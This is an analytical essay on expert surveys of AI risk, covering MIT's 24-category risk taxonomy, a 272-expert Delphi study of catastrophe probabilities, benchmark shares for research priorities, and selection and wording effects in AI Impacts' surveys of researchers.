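The surveys of safety researchers left out harms such as fraud and discrimination. Saeri and colleagues covered a much broader list in a study published in June 2026. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause various levels of harm over the next five years.

### The list of risks

The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues built by searching for existing classifications of AI risk. They found 74 frameworks containing 1,725 risks and sorted most of the risks into 24 categories in seven domains.

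| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | false information; loss of consensus reality (people no longer share basic facts) |
| Malicious use | disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
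| Human-computer interaction | overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics (races that lead to unsafe releases); governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones); dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting) |

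Because the list draws on so many frameworks, it is less likely than the EPA's to reflect one organization's existing programs. But it omits any harm that none of the frameworks mentioned, and it has no "other" category.

### Recruiting the panel

Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other experts came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form, and they may make up as many as 109 of the 272.

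Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most (84%) had both. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organizations and only nine at companies developing the most advanced AI. The panel was 68% male and covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe. Three came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa.

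The panel was broader than the groups of safety researchers in earlier surveys. Of the 272 panelists, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 100 in discrimination. These two groups probably overlap a good deal, because the average panelist claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks.

A broader panel reduces circularity but doesn't remove it, because all but three panelists had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than experts in general.

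The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

### Three rounds of estimates

Panelists in this Delphi study rated the risks in which they had expertise, then could revise their answers in October and again in November. The survey form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but may have encouraged some people to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 panelists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

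Some panelists changed their minds. One raised their severity rating for competitive dynamics after reading comments that traced several kinds of catastrophe to companies cutting corners on safety. Others kept their original ratings and explained why they disagreed with the group.

For its main question, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked panelists "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years. Each panelist answered by dividing 100 points among five levels. The definitions of the levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

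| Level | Injury and death | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, or minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
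| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion. After testing the survey on six experts, Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They decided against adding a sixth level to cover the gap because they thought it would make the survey too demanding. One panelist asked which level to choose for a loss in the gap.

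### The highest-rated risks

Panelists first made estimates for a *business-as-usual* scenario, in which companies and governments take no measures against AI risks beyond those they already take. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, which weights each level's number by its probability. A panelist who gave 40% to level 3, 40% to level 4 and 20% to level 5 would have an expected severity of 3.8. The table shows the five highest-ranked risks.

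| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

*Dangerous capabilities* are abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or hacking, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for such experts being too worried or too relaxed.

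The top five risks are almost tied on mean severity, but their probabilities of catastrophe differ considerably. Panelists gave misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) a higher probability of catastrophe than false information, but neither made the top five. False information ranks above them because panelists expected it to do more harm at severity levels below catastrophe.

Mean severity is a poor measure of expected harm, because each step up the scale usually means a cost about 100 times as high. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another is equally likely to cause negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the first would cost at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. The probability of catastrophe distinguishes them, though it ignores all the harm from frauds and accidents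 below the top level.

In total, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm by 2030.

### What the probabilities mean

The figures are averages of the panelists' estimates. If one expert in five gave a catastrophe an 80% chance and the other four gave it 5%, the average would be 20%, which is not close to any expert's estimate. Saeri and colleagues report that panelists disagreed most about the chances of the worst outcomes, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. These risks have no historical record on which to base an estimate.

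The headline of the study's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. A heading in MIT Sloan's summary describes catastrophic AI risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds." The paper also argues that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe as intolerable, but it adds that the estimates are not calibrated frequencies and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10%.

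A loss of $100 billion, a million deaths and human extinction all count as a "catastrophe" here, and equating the first two works out to $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two risks with the same probability of catastrophe could therefore differ enormously in expected harm.

A risk can also reach the top level without any single disaster. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, panelists treated the threshold as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and concluded that the world had already passed it. The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written several of them. One panelist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing.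 A panelist also asked whether to count all the harm from a flawed AI system or only the excess over what people would have suffered without it. Someone who counted all of it would rate the same risk higher.

### Overlapping categories

Saeri and colleagues chose this taxonomy partly because its categories were meant to be distinct, but they acknowledge that some overlap, including weapons and dangerous capabilities. One panelist cited casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine as evidence about dangerous capabilities, although the definition of the weapons category includes lethal autonomous weapons.

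Other categories are causes of harm rather than types of harm. One panelist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races between developers and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a very low rating because its effects would appear under other risks. These two panelists might expect the same outcomes and still give different ratings, because they disagree about which category a harm should count under.

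Overlap also makes it impossible to work out the chance of any catastrophe at all. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

If the same events accounted for all the estimates, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this combined probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated.

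### What mitigation might achieve

Panelists repeated their estimates for a *pragmatic mitigations* scenario, in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. They still gave five risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophe: 12% each for dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% each for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. The table compares the two scenarios for some of the risks with the highest probabilities.

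| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These differences may reflect something other than tractability. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the highest risks may have fallen the most because people are already working on them, or because they had further to fall. Comparing relative declines instead of percentage-point declines partly corrects for the second effect. By that measure, the probability falls by about 40% for power centralization and almost 60% for competitive dynamics, with the other three risks in between.

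If the five risks really are this similar in tractability, dividing research among them in proportion to risk would be a reasonable default. But the similarity could also come from how people fill in surveys. One panelist noticed that the group's estimates for overreliance had shifted by about five percentage points and wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

The scenario also doesn't specify which policies would be adopted. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a specific budget would anchor people's answers, and they admit that panelists may have imagined different policies. Few of those policies would be research. One panelist, for example, expected much of the improvement on misalignment to come from slower AI progress and rules that force companies to adopt basic security, along with methods for detecting deceptive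 models. The researchers didn't ask how much an extra year of research would help with any risk or which measures would work, and they didn't include a scenario in which existing research stops.

Panelists also rated who should deal with each risk. They gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, although they considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards can't solve problems such as power centralization, which require competition policy and protections for workers.

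### Different raters for different risks

Panelists rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Dangerous capabilities had 120 raters and false information had 71. Differences between two risks' ratings therefore partly reflect who rated them.

Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists may worry more than other people about their own subject. This would distort the ranking only if some groups exaggerated their own risk more than others did, for example if specialists in cyberattacks exaggerated more than specialists in discrimination.

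The 14 supplementary files describe the panel's makeup but don't break down the results by employer, region, gender or field. The full data are public, so other researchers could make some of these comparisons. But they could not tell whether outsiders would rate misalignment lower than specialists do, because outsiders never rated its severity.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over generalists with a record of accurate forecasting because they thought the generalists wouldn't know enough to tell 24 risks apart. They accept that this choice may have made the probabilities less accurate. They also say the panel's estimates broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude," but by that standard a forecast of 2% would agree with the panel's 20%.

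Panelists struggled most with AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. The severity scale covered harm to people, institutions and the environment, so they had to adapt it themselves. One panelist thought the risk almost certainly didn't exist, but that if it did, the suffering could vastly exceed that of all factory-farmed animals. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. They still include it when they claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations.

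### What worried the whole panel

One question avoided the problem of different raters. The whole panel saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that they were most concerned about causing harm over the next five years. The most common choices were:

1. weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
2. power centralization (23.5%)
3. disinformation and surveillance (22.1%)
4. loss of consensus reality (21.6%)
5. dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

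If the experts had each chosen three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. The most popular choice got only about twice that. Three of the five most frequently chosen risks are also among the five rated most severe. False information and competitive dynamics are not among the five most frequently chosen, despite their high severity ratings.

The difference is much larger for overreliance, which ranked 8th as a concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may choose risks that come easily to mind, especially outside their own field, or that they may care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm is psychological. A chatbot user's suicide would count as a death, but loneliness, emotional dependence and the loss of skills have no obvious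 place on the scale. Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost no papers on these subjects at AI conferences, a gap that looks more serious when judged by experts' concerns than by their severity ratings.

The five-year limit may also lower the severity ratings for slow harms. One panelist who chose overreliance as a top concern described a gradual loss of human judgment that would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. Another expected people to neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, which might be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes. If that is right, research on the problem could be urgent now even if most of the harm comes after 2030, outside the period the survey covers.

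## What the comparison shows when the numbers are put together

A literature search found no study that compares each AI risk's measured share of research with experts' estimates of its probability and severity, although one may exist. Several studies cover part of this comparison.

### Studies that come close

Slattery and colleagues introduced the 24 risk categories in *The AI risk repository* (2024). They note that the database doesn't capture how likely or severe each risk is, and recommend assessing both, partly to help address underexplored areas. Saeri and colleagues later did so, but they did not count the research on each risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard compared the topics of AI papers with the same taxonomy, but did not use estimates of risk.

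*Regulating AI* (2026) matches the risks in US state committee reports to the 24 categories. It then compares the percentage of committee reports that mention each risk with the percentage of the repository's sources that do. This shows whether legislators and researchers discuss the same risks, but not whether a risk deserves the attention it gets, because both percentages measure only discussion. The comparison is also biased toward higher percentages for the repository, because its sources all set out to classify risks, while some committee reports hardly discuss them.

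O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts about research instead of risks. To reduce uncertainty about which technical work offers "the greatest risk reduction per marginal dollar," they had 53 experts rate parts of a list of 105 research directions. These ratings are closer to what a funder needs to know, because they bear on tractability, but they don't give a benchmark share for fraud or misalignment.

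Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that Slattery is working on an AI Risk Index, which will compare what experts recommend for managing AI risks with what developers, other businesses and governance bodies do. The index could reveal gaps in practice, but not in research.

### Benchmark shares for the five highest-rated risks

The benchmark shares below cover the five risks the panel rated most severe. They are calculated from the panel's published average estimates, and Saeri and colleagues did not report them.

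Under business as usual, the five probabilities of catastrophe add up to 89.9 percentage points. Dangerous capabilities account for 21.5 of these, so their benchmark share is 21.5 ÷ 89.9, or 24%. The third column shows how far each risk's share moves if its probability goes to either end of its 95% interval while the other four stay the same.

| Risk | Share by probability of catastrophe | Range | Share with mitigations | Share by mean severity |
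|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 24% | 20% to 28% | 23% to 26% | 20% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 23% | 18% to 29% | 23% to 26% | 20% |
| Power centralization | 20% | 14% to 26% | 21% to 23% | 20% |
| Competitive dynamics | 18% | 14% to 23% | 13% to 15% | 20% |
| False information | 14% | 10% to 19% | 11% to 19% | 20% |

The mitigation column contains ranges because the paper's text implies only that false information has a probability between 5% and 10% in the mitigation scenario. Competitive dynamics drop the most in this column because panelists expected mitigation to help greatly with them. This is a reason to study them less only if the mitigation would happen without the research.

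Mean severity would divide research equally among the five risks, because their scores are almost tied.

The order changes when the benchmark is the question about top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks come first (26.8% of experts), then power centralization (23.5%), and dangerous capabilities drop to third (21.6%). Competitive dynamics and false information were outside the top five concerns, so at most 21.6% of experts chose each. Without exact figures for these two, either one could make up anywhere from almost nothing to 23% of the benchmark for these five risks.

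Even the order of the risks by probability of catastrophe is uncertain. All five published intervals include 17.5%. If a separate group of experts had rated each risk, the gap of 8.7 percentage points between dangerous capabilities and false information would have a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The 3.5-point gap between dangerous capabilities and power centralization would have a margin of about 8 points, so a different panel could easily have reversed it. But some experts rated several risks, so a proper test would need the individual answers, which are public.

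### Why these shares don't yield skew ratios

Turning the benchmark shares into skew ratios would require research shares for the same five risks, which the existing counts don't provide. None of Silva's 39 detailed categories is competitive dynamics or power centralization, and Chalkidis and Søgaard left out socioeconomic risks.

The benchmark shares would also be much smaller if the comparison covered all 24 risks. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe and the other six between 5% and 10%. These limits and the published figures would put the share for dangerous capabilities between 5% and 8%, and the share for false information between 3% and 5%.

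The probabilities all fall between 5% and 21.5%, so the largest benchmark share can be only about four times the smallest. Paper counts vary far more. In Silva's data, for example, interpretability has 761 papers and biological risk has 1. If someone calculated 24 skew ratios from these probabilities, the differences between them would mostly reflect the number of papers on each risk rather than the experts' estimates.

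### Are cognitive and mental health risks neglected?

Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 papers on cognitive and mental health in 2025 and just over 2,000 on AI safety, a research share of about 0.5%. An equal split among 24 risks would give each one 4.2%. The skew ratio is therefore 0.12, which suggests severe neglect. The table shows how the ratio changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Research share | Benchmark share | Skew ratio |
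|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split among 24 risks | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0.12 |
| Equal split among the taxonomy's seven domains | 0.5% | 14.3% | 0.04 |
| Share of experts' top concerns | 0.5% | 3% to 7% | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| Lowest possible share by probability of catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| Silva's narrower count of safety papers | 0.8% | 4.2% | 0.19 |
| The search missed nine in ten relevant papers | 4.8% | 4.2% | 1.1 |
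| Catastrophes weighted by financial loss (invented figures) | 0.5% | 0.46% | 1.1 |

An equal split is a crude benchmark because it depends on the number of categories. The closest match among the 24 is overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI, but the definition of loss of human agency also mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled." These two categories make up one of the taxonomy's seven domains, so an equal split by domain makes the neglect look worse.

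The panel's answers give better benchmarks. Overreliance ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns, so if every expert used all three choices, it received between 3% and 7% of all choices. If the benchmark is the probability of catastrophe instead, overreliance's share is at least 1%, still twice its research share. That minimum comes from giving overreliance a probability of 5% and each of the other 23 risks 21.5%.

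The finding of neglect is more sensitive to missing papers. A risk with 4.2% of the roughly 2,000 safety papers would have 83. If the search found only one in ten of the relevant papers, there were really 100, and the risk would not be neglected by this measure. The benchmark is a share of safety research, not of all 18,000 papers at these conferences, of which 100 would still be a tiny fraction. The missed papers could include some on reducing chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

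Work in other fields could do the same, though psychologists, doctors and education researchers also study other AI risks, and counting that work would raise the total. Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar pattern of topics at the one conference they checked outside the technical mainstream, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which welcomes critical and human-centered research.

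The last row of the table depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The panel's top severity level covers losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. Suppose overreliance has a 10% chance of costing $100 billion, and dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of costing $10 trillion. The expected losses are then $10 billion and $2.15 trillion. Even if these were the only two risks, overreliance would deserve 0.46% of the research, and 10 papers would be about right. A difference this large is plausible because the top level also includes threats to humanity's existence.

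So the neglect appears whichever of the panel's questions is used as the benchmark, and whether safety is defined broadly or narrowly. Anyone who disputes it has to show that most of the relevant research is missing from the count, or that other catastrophes would be far worse.

### Is false information studied too much?

Information hazards were one of the two most common safety topics in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count of conference papers. They used the term to cover factual accuracy, misinformation and disinformation. The panel's category of false information is much narrower. It covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, as when a chatbot invents a fact. Deliberate disinformation and the loss of consensus reality are separate categories.

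This mismatch could make information hazards look over-researched. Suppose they received 20% of safety papers, an invented figure. The skew ratio would be 4.8 against an equal share for false information alone (4.2%), but 1.6 against equal shares for all three of the panel's categories (12.5%). The three categories received between 15% and 22% of the experts' choices of top concerns, if every expert chose three. Against that benchmark, the ratio would be between 0.9 and 1.4, so the amount of research could be about right.

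In Silva's data, the skew ratio for misinformation and public discourse depends heavily on which field is examined. The data include 187 papers on the topic from 2020 to 2025, and Silva put all of them under ethics. They make up none of the safety papers, 2.9% of safety and ethics papers combined, and 4.4% of ethics papers alone. With a benchmark of 4.2%, the skew ratios are 0, 0.7 and 1.1. These figures exclude most research on factual errors, which Silva counted as reliability.

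Even with matched categories, the result also depends on the risk measure. If false information received 17% of the research on the five highest-rated risks, it would look slightly overstudied when judged by probability of catastrophe (a ratio of 1.2) and slightly understudied when judged by mean severity (0.9). Probability of catastrophe ignores harm below the catastrophic level.

There is good evidence that AI researchers study false information a lot, but not that they study it too much. The case that they study it too much would be stronger if its share of research were well above 20%.

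### What a sound comparison needs

Most importantly, the people who label the papers need to use the same categories as the experts who rate the risks. They also need to cover both safety and ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers give much more prominence to AI's effects on workers and the environment, while only safety papers use the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. Counting either literature alone would make the other's subjects look neglected. Environmental harm, for example, still had an estimated 12% probability of catastrophe with mitigations. Silva found only 33 papers on environmental and societal impact, all under ethics, so a count of safety papers would have included none.

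The labels need testing. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, researchers had a language model classify each incident three times and kept only the categories it chose at least twice. Repeating the classification removes some random errors, but the model could still misread a category the same way every time, so people should check a sample. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the differences between their sources.

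Researchers should then repeat the calculation with several measures of risk and several ways of counting research. The risk estimates are easy to get because MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the panel's answers, lets users switch from catastrophic harm to other levels of severity. Combining the two highest levels would be a useful test, since it would include harms such as a $5 billion fraud. Labeling thousands of papers by risk would take much more work.

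The result should be a range. For cognitive and mental health, the research share in the examples runs from 0.5% to 4.8%, and the benchmark share from 1% to 14% even without the invented financial losses. The skew ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to almost 5. Reporting only 0.12 would hide this uncertainty, most of which exists because nobody knows how many relevant papers the search missed.

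### Why a skew doesn't reveal its cause

Even if a comparison met all of these requirements and showed that AI researchers neglect addiction and the loss of skills, it wouldn't show why. Companies and grantmakers may have other priorities, or researchers may lack data on how people use chatbots. Pressure to publish quickly may discourage studies that follow people for months. The people who choose research topics may also rarely suffer these harms themselves because of their age, income or background. Each of these would lead to few papers and therefore a low skew ratio. A low ratio could also reflect a sensible choice, if the problem is unusually hard or other fields are already working on it.

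Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while only about 1% include studies of people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. It is hard to show that someone has lost a skill without studying that person, so these figures fit the explanation that researchers choose what is easy to publish. But the figures would be the same if researchers lacked money for human studies, or if most people in the field had trained as computer scientists.

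Limited access to company records seems to explain only part of why safety papers rarely draw on deployed systems. In Silva's data, 0.8% of safety papers did so, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Ethics researchers probably have no better access to these records, so safety researchers could do more of this work. Some questions, such as whether heavy users become more dependent over several years, may still require records that only the companies have.

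FAccT attracts many critics of technical AI safety, so the similar pattern there is some evidence against blaming that field's culture. But researchers at FAccT may face the same limits on money and data. Chalkidis and Søgaard say future work needs to test the causes they suggest.

Such tests would have to look at cases where one cause changes and the others don't. If a company released years of anonymous chatbot conversations and papers on addiction soon followed, a lack of data had probably been holding researchers back. If conferences rejected papers on addiction more often than equally good papers on other subjects, publication would be part of the problem. To test whether demography matters, someone could compare the topics of researchers from different backgrounds who have similar jobs and funding. Silva's classification can't do this because it used only titles and abstracts, which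 don't describe the authors' backgrounds.

How to correct a skew depends on what causes it. New grants would do little if companies kept the necessary data secret, and getting access to that data would not help much if researchers couldn't publish their results.

Some biases would not produce a skew. Most panelists were men, and most came from North America or Europe. If AI researchers have similar backgrounds and both groups overlook the same harm, its research share and benchmark share will both be low. The skew ratio could then be close to 1, even though the harm is serious and hardly anyone studies it.

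## How estimates change with who is asked

Almost all the experts behind the benchmark shares had worked on AI risk, so their estimates may favor the risks the field already studies.

### The circularity argument

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who think a risk is large are more likely to make a career of studying it.
2. Once they do, most of their colleagues also think it is large.
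3. Anyone who wants expert estimates of the risk surveys these people, and the most worried are the most likely to answer.
4. So the experts' estimates would be high whether or not the risk is large, and their agreement with the field's priorities is weak evidence that the priorities are right.

This doesn't imply that the estimates are wrong. Worried people could flock to a risk that really is enormous.

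The premises describe who enters the field, how people in it influence each other and who answers the survey. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think the chance of a catastrophe is 30%, and the other 900 think it is 2%. Fifty of the more worried group and ten of the others go into AI safety. After a few years among worried colleagues, those ten raise their estimates to 10%. A survey then gets answers from 30 of the fifty and two of the ten.

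| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 AI researchers | 4.8% |
| The 60 who enter AI safety | 25% |
| The same 60 a few years later | 27% |
| The 32 who answer the survey | 29% |

The survey average is six times the average for all AI researchers, although only ten people changed their minds. Most of the increase comes from who entered the field, so a 100% response rate would lower the survey average only to 27%.

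Defenders of expert estimates can reply that concern may result from knowledge. A structural engineer may worry more than the tenants about a crack in a wall, but the tenants' calm isn't evidence that the building is safe. If safety researchers are worried because they understand AI better, adding outsiders to the survey would make the benchmark worse.

If selection into the field explains the specialists' high estimates, people should already give high estimates on arrival, whereas learning or pressure from colleagues would raise their estimates afterward. Most of the 75 safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 had become less worried about the superintelligence scenario since entering the field, which fits neither selection nor learning well. An experiment could test the effect of learning by giving randomly chosen outsiders the main arguments on both sides and measuring whether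 their estimates move toward the specialists'. Researchers could also compare forecasts with events, since people who are worried because they understand AI better should be better at predicting its progress.

### Asking AI researchers in general

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, so surveying them avoids the selection effect of asking only people who chose to work on safety. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four such surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which had 352 respondents in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the surveys of 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts conducted the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

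For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked for the addresses of everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and found one for 92% of them. It offered $50 for taking part and sent several reminders. One question was how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Survey | Response rate | Respondents | Median probability |
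|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 17% | 738 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 15% | 2,778 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 1,580 | 10% |

The median doubled between the last two surveys, but opinion changed much less. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, averaged over three versions of the question. In 2024, the share was 51%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

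The 75 safety and governance researchers gave a median of 10% in 2020 for an existential catastrophe from AI. The figure for AI researchers was 5% in 2022 and 2023, and 10% in 2024. In the invented example, selection into the field multiplied the average estimate by five. The real difference looks smaller, although the questions were not identical and AI researchers may have adopted some of the safety field's views by 2024.

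AI researchers are also a self-selected group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of them may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to end in disaster have a reason not to build it, so selection into AI research could lower estimates of harm, just as selection into safety research could raise them.

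Other surveys of AI researchers have produced results in the same general range. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of that survey's target population took part.

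Machine-learning researchers outside AI safety also support safety research. Those surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported only moderate familiarity with AI safety, but 68% wanted their field to prioritize it more. In AI Impacts' surveys, the share who wanted society to prioritize it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. These results are evidence for more safety research overall, but not for any particular way of dividing it among risks.

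Grace and colleagues asked about one problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in AI. But respondents generally did not consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

### How the wording changes the answers

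AI Impacts gave different versions of its extinction question to random groups, so differences between the groups' answers should come mainly from the wording. One version covered extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Another covered only cases caused by humans' inability to control AI systems. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the first question includes every case in the second. Yet in 2023 the median was 10% for the narrow question and 5% for the broad one.

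Rounding exaggerates this difference too, since 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on the narrow question and 47% did on the broad one. But if naming a cause makes it seem more likely, a taxonomy that describes one kind of catastrophe in vivid detail and others in general terms could inflate the first kind's share of the benchmark.

The format of the answer had a larger effect. Respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad" an average of 9%, compared with 16.2% on the broad extinction question. They had to assume that such AI would exist, which should, if anything, have raised their answers. People may give bad outcomes a lower probability when their answers for good and bad outcomes must total 100%.

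Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events should be similar. In 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098.

The most extreme example comes from Karger and colleagues (2023), whom Grace and colleagues cite. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X." AI Impacts argues in the *FAQ* on its methods that this effect is unlikely to account for the researchers' answers, because someone who means one in a million might type 0% or 1%, but hardly 5%. AI Impacts also knows of only one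 study that found the effect. AI researchers who had thought more about the social effects of advanced AI, and so had probably met more examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the others.

Because wording matters so much, a difference between two groups is hard to interpret unless both answered the same question.

### Who answers and who doesn't

A 15% response rate leaves room for large errors. If 47% of the people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, but only 20% of those who did not answer would have, the true figure for all AI researchers would be 24%.

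AI Impacts tried to prevent self-selection in its 2023 survey by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress." People who disliked questions about extinction could have left when they reached them, but 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

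That last result makes it unlikely that worried people produced the 5% median by answering in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about whether dismissive people stayed away, because even the respondents who had barely thought about the subject chose to take the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why, but only about a dozen did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they did not want to contribute to the likely effects of such research, such as slower AI progress or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

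Open Philanthropy, one of the two organizations that paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, also supports AI safety research and so has an interest in the results. AI Impacts replies that it could easily find money for this work elsewhere, and that much of the budget went to respondents to reduce bias.

Samples that people choose to join can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 2023 median for AI researchers. Different wording, multiple-choice answers and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who attend a talk on existential risk from AI are probably more worried about it than most.

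Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at at least 10%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges interviewing a disproportionate number of people from safety teams.

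### Are skeptics less informed?

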